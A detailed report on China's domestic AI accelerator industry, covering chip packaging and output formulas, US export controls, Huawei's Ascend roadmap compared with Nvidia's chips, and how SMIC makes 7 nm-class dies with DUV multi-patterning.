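# China's domestic AI chips: design, manufacturing capacity and whether supply can meet demand

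## What an AI accelerator is made of and how output is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. China's leading counterpart is the Ascend series from Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms and electronics maker, and several smaller Chinese firms also design accelerators. Since 2019 the United States has cut off first Huawei, and then much of the rest of China's chip industry, from the foreign factories, machines and memory that such chips depend on. Chinese companies are trying to make accelerators at home instead. Nearly every figure for how many they produce is an outsider's estimate, and two estimates for the same year can differ fourfold.

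### From silicon to server

"Chip" can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a finished device with several dies inside. A factory prints the same circuit many times on a wafer, a 300 mm disc, and then saws the wafer into dies. The dies that do the arithmetic are called logic dies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a logic die can be no larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two logic dies of nearly that size. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, has two of about 665 mm² each.

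Arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, so chipmakers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the logic dies. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Blackwell has eight stacks. Each stack exchanges data with the logic through thousands of tiny wires, far more than a circuit board could fit in so small a space, so logic and memory sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that holds only copper wiring. The industry calls this joining step advanced packaging and its product a package. Mistakes at this step are expensive because a failed package can waste good logic dies and good memory.

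Packages then go onto boards, boards into servers and servers into racks. The fastest network in the system connects a group of accelerators so that they can work closely together, and this group is called a scale-up domain. Nvidia's standard domain is a rack of 72 GPUs, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend accelerators over 16 racks.

Few companies do more than one or two of these jobs. Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes them and does much of the advanced packaging. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Huawei designs the Ascend through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and its foundry in China is SMIC. Nvidia's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, while China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity. China is stronger in packaging, because firms such as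 JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Chips designed in China can also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Foundries sell their processes under names like "7 nm". The name refers to a generation of manufacturing, and the chip may have no feature that measures seven nanometres. Each new generation mainly fits more transistors into a given area, so a die can do more arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm-class process. N3P is therefore about twice as dense, though it would be more than five times as dense if the names were real lengths. The labels are also imprecise. Epoch AI calls the SMIC process 7 nm in one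 place and 5–7 nm-class in another.

### Two formulas

An accelerator needs its logic and its memory at the same time, so the scarcer of the two sets the number of finished units:

finished units = the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per package) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package) × packaging yield

Yield is the share of manufactured units that work. The count of working logic dies already excludes dies lost on the wafer, so packaging yield covers only later losses.

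Suppose a company has 1,000 working logic dies and 2,400 memory stacks in a year, and each accelerator takes two dies and eight stacks. The dies would be enough for 500 packages, but the stacks for only 300. If 80 percent of packages survive assembly, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the company ends the year with 240 accelerators and 400 working logic dies it can't use. Doubling its supply of logic dies would not raise output, while 10 percent more memory would add 24 accelerators. If the designers instead used four stacks per package, the memory would be enough for 600 packages and logic would become the limit. Output would rise to 400 accelerators, each with half the memory.

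Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the export controls, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators, because it lacked enough HBM. At two dies per package, 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 accelerators. In 2026, Epoch AI put the 2025 output at 800,000 units, with stockpiled and smuggled foreign components filling the gap. The US Commerce Department had put it at 200,000. I think the estimates differ at least partly because the formula counts all the memory a company has, and outsiders have to guess how much it has stockpiled.

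Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, and it assumes that factories reach their published capacity only at the end of the year. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for accelerators with Chinese-made HBM by three quarters.

Units of different strength don't add up to anything useful, hence the second formula:

computing power = units × performance per chip

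The usual yardstick for performance is Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950, the flagship for 2026, reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older 910C has no native support for that 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion. This overstates the 910C's relative performance wherever a developer could have run the H100 in its faster 8-bit mode.

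Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

These are figures on paper, and they leave out memory, which is the most important omission for China. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies, and so the same H100e, but one moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other 1.6. The faster version is much better for generating text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Counting by memory bandwidth also changes the national comparison. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, will reach about 1 percent of Nvidia's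 output in 2028 measured in H100e and 3.2 percent measured by bandwidth.

Paper figures also leave out networking and software. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which spend part of their time waiting for one another. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per GPU under one serving program and 9,228 under another. Huawei's software layer, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend chips to fall further short of their paper figures than Nvidia's chips do.

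### The American controls

Washington has restricted different inputs to these formulas at different times.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei goes on the Entity List; suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled goods |
| May–September 2020 | Foreign foundries that use US-derived tools need a licence to make Huawei's designs; TSMC stops supplying it |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for all of China |
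| October 2023 | Tighter chip thresholds and more tools |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and 24 types of chipmaking tool |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, needs a licence |
| July 2025 | The US government starts to license H20 sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the stronger H200; the rule follows in January 2026 |

The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and HiSilicon, with a presumption that officials would refuse a licence. A foundry in Taiwan could still make chips to Huawei's designs. The rule of 15 May 2020 in the Federal Register (2020) extended the licence requirement to such chips if they were made abroad on US-derived equipment, with a grace period until 14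 September for work already under way. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) quotes TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, as saying that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and had no plans to ship after the deadline.

In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei despite the cut-off, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP (Fortune, 2024). McGuire estimates that Huawei obtained nearly three million Ascend dies from TSMC this way over 2023 and 2024. These dies count in the first formula just as SMIC's do.

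The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) extended the controls from one company to all of China. It restricted AI chips and required licences for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic (16 or 14 nm and below) or advanced memory. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) removed the speed of a chip's links to other chips from the test for restricted chips and added a limit on performance density, to stop designers from working around the threshold. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), also from the bureau, added controls on HBM, the memory term of the formula, but by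 then Chinese firms had stockpiled a large amount of it from foreign suppliers.

The decisions of 2025 concern finished accelerators. The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Reuters). The government reversed course that summer, but sales were slow to follow. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Nvidia said that some customers had licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. The administration had also announced that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds, but Nvidia's finance chief said that no regulation to that effect existed yet (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

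The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, by McGuire's comparison. Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, capped shipments of a product to China at half of its US volume, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips first. It was unclear how many China would accept, since Beijing had already turned H20s away.

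### What keeping pace could mean

Matching Nvidia's output is the hardest standard, and the one China misses by the widest margin. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so including the other Chinese producers would raise the 2026 figure only from about 4 percent of Nvidia's output to about 5 percent. But Nvidia sells to most of the world, so China could produce far less and still meet its own companies' demand.

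Meeting Chinese demand is a lower standard, but harder to measure. McGuire notes that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the low Chinese figure mainly to the lack of chips to buy. If he is right, current spending is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies would buy if they could.

To train a competitive model, a developer needs enough accelerators in one place, whatever the national total. According to McGuire, the largest data centre running in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was equivalent to about 275,000 H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for three such centres. But half of the units Epoch AI counts are the low-bandwidth version of the Ascend 950, which Huawei designed for reading prompts, and many of the others will go to serving users.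 Chinese developers could also rent American chips through the cloud, which the controls still allowed when McGuire wrote. By his figures, the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a cluster just large enough to train one year's leading model would supply about a quarter of the computing power needed for the next year's.

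## Chinese chip designers and how their accelerators compare with Nvidia's

China's chip designers developed their early chips using foreign factories. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004, and for its first decade the subsidiary worked mainly on chips for phones and network equipment. Xu (2025) dates the first Ascend chip, the 310, to 2018 and the 910 to 2019 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as Huawei's rotating chairman. TSMC made the 910 on a 7 nm-class process, so Huawei had a data-centre accelerator made by a leading foundry for about a year before Washington cut off its access to TSMC. The 910B and 910C descend from the 910.

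### The other designers

Two of Huawei's rivals, Cambricon and Hygon, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body. The brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji, both researchers there, founded Cambricon in 2016. Huawei used Cambricon's neural-network design in its phones and supplied nearly all of the firm's revenue in 2017 and 2018. When Huawei switched to its own design, Cambricon turned to data-centre chips. Hygon's largest shareholder is Sugon, a supercomputer maker with roots in the academy. Hygon based its first processors on technology licensed from the American chipmaker AMD.

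A later group of chip designers drew on people from American GPU companies. Zhang Jianzhong ran Nvidia's business in China before he founded Moore Threads in 2020. The founders of Enflame (2018) and MetaX (2020) had worked at AMD. Biren's founder, Zhang Wen, came from the AI company SenseTime and hired designers from Nvidia and AMD. State-backed funds invested in several of these firms. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong a month later. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) in its listing.

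Some chip designers have close ties to internet companies. Kunlunxin began inside the search company Baidu, and T-Head belongs to Alibaba. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is an investor in Enflame and its main customer. A designer can sell an immature chip to a customer that is also its investor, because that customer's engineers have a reason to make the chip work.

Biren's first big chip suggests that a lack of design talent did not hold these firms back. In August 2022 the company presented the BR100, which on paper did about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, as many as Nvidia's H100. Biren had designed it for TSMC's 7 nm process. US export controls cut off its access to that process in October, and Biren had to fall back on weaker products.

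TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, has estimated how these companies divide the Chinese market for AI servers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports its figures from June:

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
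| Foreign companies, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |

According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a report on a Russian trade site, Huawei's Xu similarly said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

TrendForce's forecast suggests a lower share for Huawei than Epoch AI's assumption that the company supplies 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power. Even if Cambricon and the other independent firms sold nothing, Huawei would have only 56 of the 79 percentage points that go to Chinese designs, or 71 percent. The two figures measure different things, and Huawei's chips may be more powerful than its rivals' on average, which would make its share of computing power higher. But even if that share were 60 percent, China's total for 2026 would be only about 6 percent of Nvidia's output instead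 of 5.

### Matrix processors and GPUs

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Huawei built the Ascend around that operation. Each main core of the Ascend 910 has a unit that multiplies two 16×16 matrices in one step, which takes 4,096 multiplications. A smaller vector unit handles other calculations. Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin took broadly similar approaches.

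A GPU, by contrast, is built around thousands of small general-purpose arithmetic units, a legacy of computer graphics. Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Hygon make chips of this kind. Their general-purpose hardware takes up silicon that a matrix processor could use for multiplication, but it lets programmers move code from Nvidia's chips more easily.

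The difference matters most for vector work, where the two kinds of chip have used different styles of programming. In SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), one instruction acts on a whole block of numbers. This is efficient for adding two long lists, because the numbers already lie side by side. It suits a recommendation system less well, because to suggest a video the system looks up entries scattered across an enormous table, and the programmer first has to gather them into blocks.

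In SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), the programmer writes instructions for one small task, or thread, as if it ran alone. The hardware runs threads in groups, 32 at a time on Nvidia's chips, and each thread can fetch data from its own address. If threads in a group need to do different things, the hardware does them in turn while the other threads wait. That wastes time, but the programmer doesn't have to arrange everything in advance. CUDA works this way, so much existing AI code is written for it.

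The Ascend 950 supports both SIMD and SIMT. Xu said that SIMD would handle blocks of data and SIMT more fragmented data, and that the combination would make the chip easier to program. Huawei also cut the smallest amount of data the chip can fetch from memory at once from 512 bytes to 128. When a program needs a single 128-byte entry, the older chip still fetches 512 bytes, so three quarters of the traffic is wasted.

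SIMT lets engineers who know CUDA rewrite a CUDA program for an Ascend without rethinking it, though the program won't run there unchanged. Huawei needs such engineers. It had 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), while Nvidia counts millions of registered developers.

### The chips on paper

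The table below gives peak computing rates in PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (FP8 and FP4). Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. The Ascend figures up to 2026 come from Xu and Epoch AI. Those for 2027 onwards come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) and describe chips that Huawei has only announced. The Nvidia figures come from Epoch AI and Nvidia's published specifications, and exclude the higher rates that Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros.

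| Chip | Date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | none (0.78 at 16 bits) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
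| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Huawei's 950DT trails Nvidia's B300 by a margin that varies with the measure. At FP4, the B300 delivers 13.5 PFLOPS and the 950DT delivers 2, a 6.75-fold gap. The gap is 4.5-fold at FP8, because Nvidia devoted more of the B300 to 4-bit arithmetic, and only twofold in memory bandwidth. The 950DT would therefore compare better for a company that mostly generates text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, than for one that trains models in 8-bit numbers.

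The 950DT's lower price narrowed its gap with Nvidia's B300 further, but Huawei is now raising that price. Epoch AI guessed that a 950DT cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 gives 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. Huawei has since told customers that the 950DT will cost 60 percent more because components are scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's guess was right for the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 now offers 60 percent more bandwidth per dollar.

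The Ascend 910C's specifications also overstate its performance relative to Nvidia's H100. On paper, it has 79 percent of the H100's 16-bit processing rate, but McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performs only 60 percent as well.

### Why the 950 is weaker than the chip it replaces

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's computing rate multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Ascend 950 scores 36 percent lower on this measure than the earlier 910C. The 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 12,500, while the 950 performs 1,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 8,000.

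The 950 has less silicon. Huawei cut its two logic dies by 40 percent, from about 665 mm² each to about 400, while arithmetic throughput per square millimetre barely changed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, since smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. McGuire goes further, arguing that most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies may have come from TSMC and that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Both explanations could be right if Huawei used large dies while it had TSMC's and chose smaller ones when it had to rely on SMIC.

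Despite its lower score, the 950 outperforms the 910C in some ways. It runs a model that works in 8-bit numbers at 1 PFLOPS, compared with 0.78 PFLOPS for a 910C running the same model at 16 bits. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the 950's rate to 2 PFLOPS. Its links to other chips are also 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

### One die, two chips

A language model answers a question in two stages, and each version of the 950 suits one of them. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. In the chips' names, PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT stands for decode and training.

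A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token needs about 200 billion operations to process each token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 2,000 trillion operations, or two seconds at the 950's FP8 rate. If each parameter is stored in one byte, the chip also has to read 100 GB from memory, but it can read each parameter once and use it for all 10,000 tokens. That reading takes 0.06 seconds on the 950PR and 0.025 on the 950DT, a difference the user would not notice.

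In decode, the chip has to read all 100 GB of parameters again for every new token. This limits a single user to 16 tokens a second on the 950PR and 40 on the 950DT, although either chip can do enough arithmetic for 5,000. Operators use some of that spare capacity by serving many users at once, since one read of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth.

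The split lets Huawei save its best memory for decode and training. Xu described the 950PR's memory as a low-cost kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the memory in phones, which CXMT could already make in large amounts when the 950PR went into production. Huawei can therefore sell hundreds of thousands of 950PRs without using up scarce HBM. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips.

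### Has Huawei closed the gap?

Huawei originally planned to release the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, and a company presentation in April still showed that date (Huawei, 2026). On 17 September David Wang, the current rotating chairman, changed the plan to two versions, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead. The 970 and 980 follow in 2028 and 2029.

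Some of the specifications changed too. Shilov (2026) points out in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 rate is double what Huawei had led people to expect. In 2025 Huawei planned for the 970 to reach 4 PFLOPS at FP8 and 8 at FP4, and the new figures are 3.6 and 14. Huawei is putting its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running trained models.

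Before the announcement, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It expected the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, to be the 970 in late 2028. The B200 does about 4.5 PFLOPS at FP8 and 9 at FP4, and has 8 TB/s of bandwidth. Against the new roadmap, the estimate holds up in one column of the table and not in the others:

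- At FP8, the 960DT will match the H100 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it. Even the 970 falls short of the B200, so Huawei won't pass that chip until the 980 in 2029.
- At FP4, the 960PR comes close to the B200 in the third quarter of 2027, a little under three years behind.
- In memory bandwidth, the 960DT overtakes the B200 in early 2027, a little over two years behind.

For training, which relies more on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the estimate that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia still looks about right, or even slightly low. For serving models, it now looks too high, provided that Huawei's chips arrive on time and perform as announced.

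The relative gap also shrinks, at least for a while. Rubin's 35 PFLOPS at FP4 is 17.5 times the 950's rate, the gap Epoch AI expected by 2027, but 8.75 times the 960DT's and 4.4 times the 960PR's. McGuire had calculated from the old roadmap that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027. The 960DT brings that date forward by nine months. It is only about 1 percent faster than the H200 at FP8, but has twice the memory capacity and bandwidth.

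A launch date is weak evidence of volume, however. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter of 2026, so Huawei is promising its successor, the 960DT, within about a quarter of that launch. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and The Straits Times notes that it has disclosed little about how it produces its in-house memory. The 960DT needs 288 GB of that memory, twice as much as the 950DT, and has twice the computing power. If memory limits Huawei's output, switching to the 960DT would halve the number of chips it can make and leave their total computing power unchanged.

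## How SMIC prints 7 nm-class chips without EUV lithography

SMIC makes the logic dies of the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3 too and the 970 to move to its successor, N+4, in 2028. TSMC prints the finest layers of its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but China cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength, so SMIC has to print each of its finest layers in several rounds.

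### What one exposure can print

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating, rather like a photograph, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this for layer after layer of the chip. A formula sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

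The pitch is the distance between the starts of neighboring lines. If lines and gaps are equally wide, each line is half a pitch wide. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the chemistry of the coating and the angle of the light. Engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25, according to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners.

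The best DUV scanners use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, by ASML's figures. They are called immersion scanners because a film of water fills the gap between lens and wafer. Most EUV scanners in use have an aperture of only 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With k1 at 0.28, which is demanding but workable, the smallest half-pitches are:

- immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = about 40 nm
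- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = about 11.5 nm

The manufacturer's ratings are close to these results. Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven*, a catalogue page, lists a half-pitch of 38 nm for immersion DUV and 13 nm for EUV. The pitch is twice the half-pitch, so the closest lines one DUV exposure can print are 76 to 80 nm apart. Even at the physical limit of k1, they would be more than 71 nm apart.

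The tightest wires on an N+3 chip are 32.5 nm apart. SMIC could not print them in a single exposure with 193 nm light, however much its lenses or chemistry improved.

### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

The usual solution is self-aligned double patterning. Starting from lines 80 nm apart, it works like this:

1. The scanner prints the lines, and etching trims each one to a width of 20 nm. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
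2. A deposition machine covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. A plasma etches straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each mandrel.
4. A different plasma removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, or spacers, remain where each mandrel stood, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart.
5. A last etch transfers the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

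The process is called "self-aligned" because the mandrels fix the position of the spacers, so the extra lines don't require a second exposure lined up with the first.

In quadruple patterning, the factory uses the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. SMIC seems to use this method to make its transistors' fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current. It prints lines 128 nm apart, then halves the spacing to 64 nm and again to 32 nm. The scanner can print the original lines easily because 128 nm is far above the DUV limit. Depositing the films and etching are harder, because an error of a nanometre matters.

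*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a test of the method. The researchers started with lines 90 nm apart, which gives a final pitch of 22.5 nm, and made fins 7 nm wide at the top. The spacing was off by only half a nanometre on average, but making the line edges smooth enough was harder.

Both methods produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory therefore cuts the lines with further exposures, and it needs an additional mask if two cuts are too close together for one. SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker with ties to Huawei, has patented a variation that cuts the first set of spacers before adding the second, as chentfred explains in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*. At that stage the lines are still twice as far apart as in the final pattern, which should make them easier to cut accurately.

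### What the extra steps cost

The first drawback of making these chips without EUV is that it takes more machine time. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page lists that DUV scanner at 330 wafers an hour. If a layer takes one exposure for the mandrels and two for the cuts, the scanner can finish only 110 wafers an hour. An EUV scanner prints about 170 an hour by the catalogue's figures, and might need only one pass. The DUV factory also needs more machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

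Alignment is another constraint, because each cut has to land on the right line and each layer has to line up with the one below. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reports that ASML allows a total misalignment of 3.5 nm on a 7 nm chip, of which the scanner may contribute 2.5 nm. For a 5 nm chip, the limits are 2.4 and 1.9 nm. The NXT:1980Fi is rated at 2.5 nm, so it meets the 7 nm requirement but not the 5 nm one. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, nonetheless think that the NXT:1980 series can make 7 nm-class logic and probably finer chips, if the owner can ignore or subsidise the low throughput and yield. This is compatible with ASML's limits, because a factory that exceeds them can still make working dies, though it will discard more.

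Spacers have their own alignment problem. If the mandrels in the example above come out 22 nm wide instead of 20, the two spacers on each mandrel are 42 nm apart, while neighboring spacers on adjacent mandrels are 38 nm apart. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this pitchwalking and warns that it can hurt a chip's speed, power efficiency or signal quality. It can happen in either of the two rounds of quadruple patterning.

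Each extra step also adds a chance that a stray particle or a bad etch will ruin a die. If each of 40 extra steps ruined 0.5 percent of the remaining good dies, together they would ruin 18 percent.

Finally, wafers spend longer in the factory. James writes in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that 7 nm production has longer cycle times and probably lower yields with DUV than with EUV, but doesn't say how much longer. If 20 extra rounds of printing and etching took a day each, a wafer would come out almost three weeks later. Engineers would also wait that much longer to find out whether a change had improved yield.

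None of this was new when SMIC started. James points out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products without EUV.

### Three generations in four products

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that SMIC has not published a roadmap for these processes. Outsiders have therefore learned about them mainly by buying products and taking them apart. TechInsights, a Canadian company that specialises in this, measures the pitch of the fins, the gates (which switch the transistors on and off) and the lowest wires, and compares the results with those for known processes.

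TechInsights found the first generation, N+1, in a Bitcoin-mining chip in July 2022. Its report *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* said only that the chip might lead to "a true 7nm process" with the compact logic and memory cells that a processor needs. After a closer look, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process. Design & Reuse's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022) raised doubts, noting that the fins were further apart than on TSMC's 10 nm process. A mining chip was also weak evidence of what SMIC could do, because it repeats one simple circuit many times and needs little memory.

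Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, three years after losing access to TSMC, and TechInsights completed a first analysis of its processor, the Kirin 9000s, within days. The chip's features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of a 5 nm process. From the gate, fin and wire pitches, TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip with N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process, in hundreds of steps. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, N+2 was the most advanced process without EUV that the company had seen a Chinese foundry use to make a full processor, including its built-in memory.

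SMIC's 7 nm-class process was still a step down for Huawei, whose previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process. The new die was 107 mm², 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000's, but because the process was less dense, it almost certainly held fewer transistors.

Huawei then stayed on N+2 for two years. According to TechInsights findings quoted by Wccftech, the Kirin 9020 in the following year's Mate 70 phones had the same minimum dimensions as its predecessor and a 15 percent larger die. The third generation of the process, N+3, appeared in late 2025, when TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030 of the Mate 80 Pro Max.

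### Inside N+3

The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from SemiAnalysis. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The wiring layers in a chip are numbered upward from M0, the lowest.

| Layer | Pitch on N+3 (nm) | Pitch on TSMC N6 (nm) | Patterning on N+3 |
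|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 | 34 | quadruple |
| M0 | 32.5 | about 40 | quadruple |
| M1 | 38 | 57 | double |
| M2 | 40 | about 40 | double |
| M3 | 44 | about 40 | double |
| M4–M6 | 80–82 | – | single |

Ahmad and Wagner inferred the patterning up to M2 from the shapes and widths of the lines. The entries for M3 to M6 follow from the resolution formula. M1's 38 nm pitch is exactly at the limit of double patterning, which is half the 76 nm limit of a single exposure.

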